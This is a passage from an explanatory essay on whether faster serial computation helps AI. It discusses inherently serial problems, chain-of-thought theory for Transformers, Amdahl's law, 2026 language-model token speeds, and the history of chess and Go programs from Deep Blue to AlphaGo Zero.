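The support for these varies a lot. Given the assumption about TC, the case for cellular automata is solid. For mechanics, Liu and colleagues rely on a 1982 result by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, who showed that billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can carry out any computation, so a method that could predict every arrangement of balls would have to handle every computation. For decisions, they construct artificial problems in which even an approximately optimal strategy is inherently serial, but this leaves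 open how many ordinary decisions are like that. The case for mathematical questions is the weakest. A school word problem breaks down into a network of small sums, and evaluating such networks is P-complete in general, but a school problem has only a few sums.

They also cite an experiment in which a simulated humanoid had to learn to move. A neural network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many connections. This is good evidence that depth can matter more than width. It doesn't show that walking is inherently serial, because eight layers is still a small fixed number.

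Liu and colleagues acknowledge limits to the theory. Inherent seriality, like NP-hardness, describes the worst case, so a parallel method may still handle most of the cases that come up in practice. An approximate parallel answer may also be good enough, as it arguably was for AlphaFold 2. For problems beyond P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of work, whether or not the steps must be done in order. Trying every key to a cipher, for example, works as well on a thousand slow processors as on one that is a thousand times faster.

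### What a Transformer can do in one pass

Most large language models are Transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a fixed stack of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at once. A model with 96 layers, the example Liu and colleagues use, takes 96 successive steps to produce its next token, however long the text is. An LSTM with 96 layers has to read the tokens in order, so it takes 96,000 successive steps for a text of 1,000 tokens.

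So the Transformer traded serial steps for fast training on parallel chips. On the whole this was a very good trade, and the Transformer beat the LSTM by a growing factor in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

The drawback is that a Transformer answering in a single pass can do only shallow computation. Earlier researchers had shown that, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC in which circuit depth doesn't grow with the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) proved a tighter limit for models that round every number to a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. These models can solve only problems in AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates (gates that turn on when more than half of their inputs are on).

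A theorem about ever-longer inputs doesn't necessarily limit what a Transformer can do at the lengths people use. AC⁰ doesn't include parity, the problem of telling whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd number of ones, yet Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough for parity in their own tests. In their survey of these results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) also point out that small choices in the mathematical model, such as whether numerical precision is fixed or may grow with the input, can significantly change what a Transformer can compute.

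### How writing out the steps lifts the limit

A model can get around its fixed depth by writing out intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. Each token it produces becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from those results. If the 96-layer model writes 32,768 tokens before it answers, it takes 3,145,728 successive steps.

Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth Transformer that writes out T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Roughly, the model works out one gate at a time and writes down each result. If T can grow as any fixed power of the input length, such Transformers can solve every problem in P.

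A few words of reasoning don't help much, though. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a Transformer stays in a class fairly close to TC⁰ if its reasoning steps grow only as log N, where N is the length of the question in tokens, and many sequential problems probably need a number of steps proportional to N. For a question of 1,000 tokens, that means about a thousand tokens of reasoning rather than about ten.

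There is now also a counterpart to the time hierarchy theorem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that if the number of written steps r is at least the input length, raising the allowance from r to r^1.01, or any higher power, always makes new problems solvable. Their argument has two parts:

1. A Transformer and an ordinary computer can imitate each other without too much slowdown. Combined with the classical theorem, this shows that r⁹ steps can do more than r steps.
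2. Suppose that going from r to r^1.01 steps gained nothing. By padding the input with meaningless symbols, one can then show that going from r^1.01 to r^1.02 gains nothing either, and so on all the way up to r⁹. That contradicts the first part.

The proof doesn't need the unproved assumption that some problems in P are inherently serial. But like the classical theorem, it doesn't identify practical problems that need the extra steps.

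The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Li and colleagues trained Transformers on large amounts of synthetic data for modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, and for three tasks that computer scientists believe are serial: composing a long series of permutations, repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit. On the serial tasks, models that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers to succeed, while those that didn't needed very many or failed completely. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports the same split, with writing out the steps helping on P-complete benchmarks but not on TC⁰ tasks. It also cites a 2021 result on school mathematics, in which a model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps.

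The positive theorems all prove that a suitable Transformer exists, but not that training will find it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* leaves that question to future work. This matters for the speed thesis because a model that can write a million tokens has room for a very long calculation, but how it uses that room depends on what it learned.

### Amdahl's law

Few tasks are all serial or all parallel. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a task which doesn't speed up soon dominates the total time. If a share p of the original running time becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

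S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a program spends 95% of its time on work that can be split among processors and 5% on work that can't, 100 processors will run it 1 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17, times faster than one. With 1,000 processors it runs about 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. A single processor that was 1,000 times faster would speed up both parts, so the whole program would run 1,000 times faster.

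Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. If the part of the work that processors can share grows until it again takes up 95% of the running time, 1,000 processors get through about 950 times as much work as one. Both calculations are right, but Amdahl's applies when someone needs a particular answer sooner, and Gustafson's when the goal is to get more done in the same time.

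### How fast language models run in 2026

A standard model produces text serially, because it can't begin a token before it has finished the previous one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras. OpenAI put this at up to 14 times the standard speed, which makes the standard speed about 54 tokens a second. That is fairly typical of large models on ordinary chips. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, for example, reports 78.1 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A few models on special hardware exceed 750. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports nearly 1,000 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, and Simon Willison's weblog (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at over 1,200.

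For comparison, an adult reads English at very roughly 240 words a minute and types at perhaps 40. Counting a token as three-quarters of a word gives these ratios:

| | Tokens a second | Multiple of reading speed | Multiple of typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 0.9 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Person reading | 5.3 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 10 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 15 | 90 |
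| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 140 | 840 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 225 | 1,350 |

These are speeds of writing, and it isn't clear how to turn them into speeds of thought. People do most of their thinking without typing, while a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a short answer. Still, the figures are far below the ratio of ten million between the clock rates of processors and neurons. OpenAI doesn't say how many layers Sol has. If it had 96, then at 750 tokens a second it would get through 72,000 successive layers a second, only about 360 times Bostrom's figure of 200 cycles for a neuron. (A layer does much more than a neuron does in one cycle, so this is a comparison of step rates only.)

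Buying more ordinary chips doesn't easily raise these speeds. Cerebras (2026) explains that a graphics processor must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from separate memory chips, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Splitting the model across more processors helps at first, but they have to synchronise after every layer, and past a certain point adding another makes each answer slower. Cerebras instead builds one chip from a whole silicon wafer, with the memory beside the computing cores. Cerebras sells these chips, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the basic difficulty is familiar in parallel computing.

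Better software can also increase serial speed. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that a later OpenAI model can run up to eight times faster than in its standard mode on NVIDIA's graphics processors. OpenAI used its own models to help optimise the software, a small case of AI using insight to gain speed.

Another approach is to give up some of the serial order. A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines a whole block of text over several rounds, so it can work on many tokens at once. Willison timed one of Google's at 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second. But Liu and colleagues proved that if each round is a shallow computation and the answer has a fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model can solve only problems in the shallow class TC⁰, however many rounds it runs. The theorem doesn't cover answers that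 get longer as the problem grows, so a diffusion model that writes out long arguments might not have this limit.

Sol's Ultrafast mode is close to a pure test of speed, since Cerebras says it runs the same model with the same weights and settings. In Cerebras's measurements, it completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster and difficult exam questions, where the model spends more of its time generating text, 6.9 times faster. Both figures are well below the 14-fold peak increase in token speed. If tokens arrived 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that generating text took up about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks, and that even instant generation would make them only about 8.7 times faster. The other 12% would go on things like running tools. The estimate is rough, because the average increase in token speed may have been lower than the peak.

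### When faster steps do what more processors can't

Suppose an ordinary processor can take a million steps in the time available. The table shows the largest job it could finish and how much each form of a thousandfold increase would add. The table ignores the time processors spend communicating.

| Task | One ordinary processor | 1,000 ordinary processors | One processor 1,000× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
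| Adding up a list | 1 million numbers | about 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Repeated squaring | 1 million rounds | about 1 million | 1 billion |
| Trying every setting of n switches | 20 switches | 30 | 30 |

For the list and the switches, serial speed has no special value, and a buyer should choose whichever hardware is cheaper. Repeated squaring is different, because only the faster processor can do the larger job in time. The ordinary processor would also finish, but it would take 1,000 times as long. Faster steps therefore make the difference between a useful answer and a useless one only when the problem is a long chain of dependent steps and the answer is worthless after some deadline.

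Some of the work people give language models may fit this description. A chain of reasoning a million tokens long takes just over five hours at 54 tokens a second and about 22 minutes at 750. If an engineer has one hour to find the cause of a failure, and the reasoning needs that many dependent steps, no number of standard-speed copies will finish in time. If the copies can split up the possible causes and check them separately, they may do as well as the fast model. Most investigations probably involve both kinds of work.

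A problem can also stop being serial when somebody finds a better method. Anyone who knows the prime factors of the divisor can use a shortcut for repeated squaring. If the divisor has about 600 digits, the shortcut replaces a billion rounds with a few thousand multiplications. An ordinary processor using it would finish before one 100,000 times faster that had to go through every round.

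## Chess: seventy years of faster machines and better programs

Chess has the longest record of any task for both faster machines and better programs. People have written chess programs since the 1950s, and Elo ratings cover most of the important ones. Anyone with a laptop can also play an old program against a new one to see how much extra time the old one needs to match the new one.

Faster hardware improves a chess program's play only if the program can use the extra speed. Around 1950 Alan Turing devised a chess algorithm that looked two moves ahead. No computer of the time could run it, so he worked out its moves by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes over each. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that a modern computer does the same calculation in under five milliseconds. That is at least 180,000 times faster, but the algorithm picks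 the same moves because it still looks only two moves ahead.

### How Deep Blue won

Early programmers tried to imitate the way people think about chess. In the late 1970s, searching as fast as possible began to look more promising, according to *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999). Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips for Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, the first program to play at national master level, were made a thousand times faster.

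Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole machine sustained about 200 million, or 36 billion in the three minutes it had for a move. It looked about 12 steps ahead (six turns for each side) and followed forcing lines, such as series of checks and captures, for as many as 40. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second, and he lost the six-game match by only one point. Measured in positions, Kasparov's judgement was worth nearly a hundred-million-fold increase in speed. (A brain presumably does far more work on each position than a chip does, so the ratio in computation would be smaller.)

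Deep Blue also depended on some old insights. With a branching factor of 35, a search of every line would have used up 36 billion positions in about seven steps. Alpha-beta search let it look much further ahead. Another method, quiescence search, continues through a series of captures until the position settles. Without it, a program that stops looking just after its queen takes a pawn will count itself a pawn ahead, even if the opponent's next move captures the queen. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four steps further. The extra captures multiply the number of positions by two to four, while four more steps multiply it by up to a thousand. Quiescence search was therefore worth as much as a 250- to 500-fold increase in speed.

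Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. The score was level after four games, but he had found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu writes. For the 1997 rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed, forgoing software work that Hsu thinks could have made the machine two to four times faster.

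In early 1997 a hardware bug slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so it examined about as many positions a second as the fastest commercial program on a PC. It still won all ten of its games against two of the top commercial programs. It judged positions better, partly because its hardware did more computation on each one. Hsu says that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. At that rate even the slowed chip was doing perhaps ten times as much computation as the PC.

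The time limit mattered too, and these machines did best against people who had little time to think. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game where each side had five minutes, but none did so at normal tournament speed until 11 years later. Hsu also mentions that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to a PC program 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games but beat it 1.5 to 0.5 in slower ones.

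### What better programs are worth

One way to measure the value of newer methods is to run a modern program on an old computer, or to slow the program to the speed it would have there. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, a version of a free program that has been at or near the top of the rating lists for years. It reached Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 million instructions a second. An ordinary 486 desktop processor from 1994 manages about 70 million. Hippke concluded that better software had been worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation.

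A year later, Hippke corrected the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) by counting the positions that Stockfish examines on old processors, instead of relying on general ratings of their speed. On the new figures, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, though he warns that the match between speeds and early dates could still be wrong by a factor of a few. Thompson and colleagues wrote after the correction but repeat the 1994 date. The programs that people actually used on PCs reached Kasparov's level around 2006, so IBM gained a lead of roughly nine years by paying for a supercomputer. This is probably the best argument that chess offers for the speed thesis, because it shows that somebody willing to spend enough can have an ability long before it becomes cheap.

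The gap looks much larger when measured in positions searched. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level by searching somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 positions a move, while Deep Blue searched 36 billion, several hundred thousand times as many. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different lists and the two programs do different amounts of work on each position.

Hippke's second experiment also shows how the value of speed changes. He repeatedly halved Stockfish 8's time and played each version against the next. The individual results are noisy, so this table groups them into sixteenfold steps.

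| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Gain from 16× more | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 899 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 403 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 97 | 24 |

The last of the three gains is about a ninth of the first, whereas log-linear scaling would make all three equal. Where the curve flattens depends on the program. Stockfish 8's gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around 1 million positions a move, while Houdini 3 kept gaining at least 70 up to about 4 million.

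The reverse experiment runs an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first tried Rebel 6.0, whose predecessors were among the best programs in the world and included the 1992 world computer champion. On a modern machine, with the same time for each side, Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the size of the gap in strength remained unknown.

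So Hippke compared a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to play as well as the newer one, so eight years of programming had a compute-equivalent gain of about 32. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period. With eight times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. That was 50% of the 379-point gap between the versions on a rating list covering many programs, or 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests.

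Hippke concluded from this that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress and software the rest. But he measured how much of a software gap the hardware could close, which isn't the same as hardware's share of all the progress. Counting doublings gives that share. Software contributed five (a factor of 32) and hardware three (a factor of 8), so hardware's share was three-eighths, or about 38%, which is within his range. All his games were fast, with 30 seconds or less a side, and he only assumes that longer games would give a similar answer.

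Stockfish has continued to improve. On releasing version 17, the Stockfish team said that users upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster with about the same quality. They reported a further gain of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19, released in 2026.

Much of the recent improvement comes from judging positions with a small neural network. Larger networks judge better but take longer, which leaves time for fewer positions. As SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* explains, Stockfish's network has a big first layer that the program can update incrementally as the position changes, so it recalculates only a few small layers from scratch. This lets Stockfish use a neural network and still examine millions of positions a second.

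Brute-force computation can also be done in advance and the results stored. Databases totaling 140 terabytes now give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces on the board. Hippke estimates that they add about 50 points to a program's rating.

Better methods also need a certain amount of hardware. Hippke found that the advantage of Stockfish 8 over older programs shrank on machines as slow as those of the 1980s, where no algorithm can do much. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a larger neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium, and some networks wouldn't fit on such a machine.

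### A regression that favours hardware

Thompson and colleagues reach a very different answer. They collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and compared each one's rating with its computing power, measured in positions per second. Ratings rose by 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including any algorithmic progress independent of computing power.

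This can happen even if software matters a lot. Suppose that in every decade hardware gets ten times faster, which adds 150 rating points, and better programs add another 100. A plot of rating against computing power would then show a gain of 250 points for each tenfold increase, with every program exactly on the line. Computing power would "explain" 100% of the variation, although better programs supplied 40% of the progress. The same problem arises whenever two causes improve steadily together, and the regression had no measure of software quality that could have distinguished their effects.

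Their measure of computing power adds to the difficulty, because rewriting the code to examine twice as many positions on the same chip counts as doubling the computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, concluding that the contribution comes from computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". They also defend the direction of cause and effect by pointing out that engineers have tested faster hardware directly and spent large sums on it, though they admit that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997.

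The two studies disagree less about how much extra computation improves a given program. Hippke's figure of 189 points for eight times the computation is equivalent to about 210 for ten times, and the Deep Blue team had planned on 200. These figures apply to the middle of the range of hardware speeds; Stockfish 8 gained about 750 points per tenfold increase at the slow end and about 80 at the fast end. A straight line through sixty years of chess programs does not show this flattening, because whenever one program's gains from faster hardware were running out, a better program appeared that could make more use of it.

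The effects of hardware and software are hard to separate even when a jump in ratings can be dated exactly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress in the top rating on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. That year, some programs on the list moved to a much faster computer, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings also jumped on other lists that kept their old hardware, so the new program was clearly part of the cause. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the same time, a fair guess at the new computer's contribution.

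### One network with more and more search

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement, because the program stays the same while the amount of search changes. Braun trained a neural network with 6.32 million parameters (adjustable numbers) by having it play against itself for two and a half days. The final training run cost $43.20 in rented hardware.

For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability of being the right one and estimates who will win. Without search, the program simply plays the most probable move. With search, it goes down the tree of possible moves repeatedly, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have worked out well so far, but also trying some that it has explored less. Each pass ends at a new position, which the network evaluates, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every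 move along the way. Braun counts each pass as one search.

Braun tested the network in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13. He limited Stockfish to searching fixed numbers of positions, using limits for which ratings had already been published. The smaller network in the table has about 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer than the larger one, and he trained it on positions from the self-play games. The brackets show 95% intervals.

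| Searches per move | Full network | Gain | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 (1,608–1,710) | | |
| 100 | 2,456 (2,400–2,512) | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 (2,875–2,977) | 469 | |
| 10,000 | 3,114 (3,065–3,163) | 189 | 2,697 (2,640–2,753) |
| 100,000 | 3,251 (3,206–3,297) | 137 | 2,873 (2,819–2,935) |

A network that plays like a club player without search plays well above any human's level after 100,000 searches, which Braun estimates would take less than five seconds. But nearly 80% of the improvement comes from the first 1,000 searches, and the other 99,000 add 326 points. The last two gains, of 189 and 137 points, are each uncertain by about 70 points, so the drop between them could be chance, but the overall decline in gains could not. Braun also played each version against a second opponent of different strength, and the gains shrank in those matches too.

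The intervals don't include any error in the published ratings for Stockfish. At the higher settings, the program ran up to 16 searches at once, so it chose some of them before others had finished. This may have weakened its play a little and made the curve flatten slightly sooner.

With 100,000 searches, the smaller network was no better than the full network with 1,000. (Its estimate is 52 points lower, but the intervals overlap.) Each of its searches takes less time, however. Braun timed a similar small network against one 13.2 times its size, and the small one completed 186 searches in the time the larger one took for 64. That is only 2.9 times as many, because keeping track of the tree takes time whatever the size of the network. At that rate, the smaller network's 100,000 searches take as long as about 34,000 by the full one, so the full network's better judgement was worth about a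 34-fold increase in computing time. Counting only the arithmetic inside the networks, the factor would be about 7.5.

When neither network searched much, the small one needed a smaller multiple of the large one's searches to match it. In the earlier test, it matched the large network's 64 searches with 850, about 13 times as many. The later test, where the factor was 100, used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern fits what Gundlach and colleagues found with language models, where the advantage of the better design grew with scale.

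### Why the returns shrink

Part of the reason is that a longer search can improve a program's play only when it changes the move. A short search catches the common blunders, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it. A search ten times longer mostly picks the same move, and the additional mistakes it catches are rarer and usually smaller.

Chess programmers have argued for decades about whether searching deeper brings diminishing returns. Heinz tested this at MIT with 17,150 games in which Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, played against itself with one side searching one step deeper. He varied the depth from 5 to 12 steps and found diminishing returns with 95% confidence. More recent programs behave similarly. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55 points when its time doubled from one second to two, then 47, 44 and 34 from the next three doublings.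 Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27 from the same doublings.

Draws also reduce the measured gains. Nearly everyone who works on chess programs believes that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player couldn't beat a nearly perfect one very often. If 90% of games are draws and the stronger program wins the rest, it scores 0.55 per game (0.45 from draws and 0.10 from wins), which the Elo formula converts to a lead of only 35 points. With 50% draws, the greatest possible lead would be 191 points. A program near the top could therefore get much better at choosing moves and gain almost no Elo points.

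A contributor to the forum thread *Doubling of time control* calls this a fundamental flaw in the Elo model, because a program with an hour to think will clearly choose better moves than one with a second. In the same thread, cdani quotes a message from Laskos, who discusses a possible ceiling 400 to 500 Elo points above the best programs of the time. Laskos compares chess to checkers, where the program Chinook was drawing 99% of its games against itself at least ten years before researchers proved that perfect play leads to a draw. By March 2026, a participant in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* was claiming that doubling a top program's speed now gains almost nothing, compared with about 70 points in the past.

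Much of the decline in gains begins while there are still plenty of points left to win, so the ceiling doesn't fully explain it. This matters because a decline caused only by the ceiling would be weak evidence about tasks without one. Braun's gains had already shrunk a lot at 3,251, roughly 400 points below the top of the scale he was using. He doesn't expect more training of the same kind to close that gap, and thinks it would probably take changes such as a much larger network or deeper search during training. Stockfish 8's gains per doubling had also more than halved well before it reached 3,200.

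Measured improvement also depends on the choice of opponent. Testing a program against a slightly better version of itself can inflate the difference between them. The usual explanation is that the two versions share most of their weaknesses, and the better one finds nearly every good move the other finds and a few more, so it wins more consistently than it would against a program with different strengths. This would explain why Stockfish 13 is 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests but 379 points above it on the list with many opponents.

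Stockfish's developers also begin their test games from openings that favour one side, with each program playing both sides in turn. By 2023, so few games from balanced openings had a winner that testing with them wasted computer time. Unbalanced openings make small improvements visible, but they also make them look bigger. *Useful data*, a page of the project's measurements, lists a gain of 2.1 points from a 1% increase in speed in short games and 1.4 in longer ones. Compounded to a doubling of speed, those gains would be roughly 150 and 100 points, several times what rebel13.nl measured for Stockfish 14. Both sets of measurements may be right for their own conditions, but neither shows how much speed helps in general.

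### An unusually good case for search

Chess suits a fast machine because its rules are exact. When Deep Blue looked 12 steps ahead, every position it examined could really arise. It could work out the result of any move from the rules, without running an experiment, and it could try a line billions of times without consequences. In most practical planning, a program has to guess what will happen next. To prepare for a negotiation, for example, it would need a model of how the other people will react. If the model is wrong, searching a thousand times further through its predictions won't help much, and may make the program more confident in a bad plan.

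The goal is just as clear, because every game ends in an undisputed win, loss or draw. With enough computation, a program would need no judgement, because it could follow every line to the end of the game and work backwards. Deep Blue had nowhere near enough, but clear results still let developers test a new idea over thousands of games and keep it only if the program wins more of them. Much of the software progress in chess came from this kind of testing, which also uses a lot of computation.

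Chess search also divides well among processors. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish gains 327 points from running on eight processor threads instead of one in the same time. With eight threads, it loses by 66 points to a single thread given eight times as long, so if the gains add up evenly, eight threads are worth about 5.6 times the speed of one.

Even with all these advantages, the returns from added speed fell steeply, and programmers kept finding methods worth a speedup of tens or hundreds of times. Other games with exact rules were harder still. Hsu thought in 1999 that the skills behind Deep Blue could also conquer shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, but that Go "might still be well beyond a computer's reach in the near future".

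## Go and Hex: when search is used to learn

Computers took almost nineteen years longer to beat a top player at Go than at chess. In 1997, as Thompson and colleagues recall, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer victory at Go might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer".

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They score points for the territory they surround and can capture enemy stones by enclosing them. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. At a branching factor of 250, the 36 billion positions that Deep Blue examined for a move would cover every line of play only about four moves deep, or about nine with alpha-beta search at its best.

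A short search would have mattered less if Go programs could have judged the positions at the end of it. In chess, adding up the value of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are identical, and a stone's value depends on the arrangement around it, such as whether its group has room to survive. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this is why hand-written scoring rules failed in Go after succeeding in chess.

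### Judging a position by playing it out

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, judges a position by playing thousands of random games from there to the end and counting the wins. The rules give an exact result for each finished game, so the program doesn't need a scoring rule. It also keeps a tree of the moves it has tried, returning most often to those that have done well while still trying some neglected ones. The tree therefore grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

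The new method soon brought a program to advanced amateur level on a small 9 × 9 board. Programs later reached strong amateur level on the full board, helped by hand-written rules that made the random games more sensible, but progress then stalled below professional strength.

Playing more purely random games is a poor use of extra speed. *AlphaViT* (2024) cites a test in Connect Four, where a program that played 10,000 random games for each move won only 19.8% of its matches against an alpha-beta search eight steps deep. In *AlphaViT*'s own measurements, ratings rose quickly up to about 400 random games a move and slowly after that. Extra games mostly give a more precise estimate of how the position would turn out if both sides played at random, which can differ from how it would turn out under good play.

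DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to search. One, trained on 30 million positions from expert games, picked out the moves worth examining. The other estimated who would win. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

Hardware had improved a lot by then too. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. In Go, that increase would let a program that examines every line look less than two steps further ahead.

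Thompson and colleagues repeated their chess analysis on 104 results by Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as the 242 they found in chess. But computing power explained only 49% of the variation in ratings, compared with 88% in chess. Go programs were typically rated about 400 points above or below the trend. At the average rate, gaining 400 points would take about 40 times more computing power. Some of this scatter is probably measurement error, because the ratings had to be estimated from the ranks of human opponents and the size of their handicaps. The rest is consistent with a few new methods having made a large difference. As in chess, hardware and methods improved together, so the 246-point gain can't be attributed to computing power alone.

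### AlphaGo Zero's loop

In 2017 DeepMind replaced AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it taught itself. Like Braun's chess network, its single neural network rates moves and predicts the winner. The network starts with random settings, so its answers are worthless at first. Training then repeats four steps.

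1. **Search.** For each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation is one pass down the tree of possible moves, ending at a new position for the network to evaluate.
2. **Play.** The program chooses a move according to how often the simulations tried it. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
3. **Learn.** The training process adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the searches, and its estimates of who will win come closer to what happened.
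4. **Replace.** If the adjusted network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current one, it takes over, and the next searches use it.

In the search step, the program goes to whichever move has the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far. U is a bonus for exploring:

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability the network assigns to the move, and c is a constant. The bonus is large for a move with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the search visits the move more. A move with a low probability can still get most of the visits if its results are good.

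Suppose the network gives the best move a probability of only 5%, but the search finds that the move is strong and spends 60% of its simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 60%, and usually raises it for similar moves in similar positions. The next search examines the move from the start and can use its 1,600 simulations to look further ahead. If it finds an even better move, training raises the network's probability for that move too.

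A program can turn speed into insight this way. The search needs 1,600 evaluations to find a good move, but the trained network can often find it with one. The loop also needs a reliable check on its results, which the rules of Go provide at the end of every game. Without that check, training could reinforce the network's mistakes.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run produced 4.9 million games in three days. If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing them one after another at 0.4 seconds a move would take more than 12 years. DeepMind could finish in three days because separate games can run in parallel. Improving the network was more serial, since each round of 25,000 games used the best network found so far, and three days allowed roughly 200 rounds.

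After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had trained for months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

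Beginners at Go learn early about ladders, which are chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a few stones, sometimes all the way across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late in training. A likely reason is that a ladder is a long chain of dependent steps, which a person can follow one move at a time but a network has to evaluate in a fixed number of layers.

### What search and learning were each worth

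DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, and entered it in a tournament against earlier versions, with five seconds per move.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | no search, one evaluation a move | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
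| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

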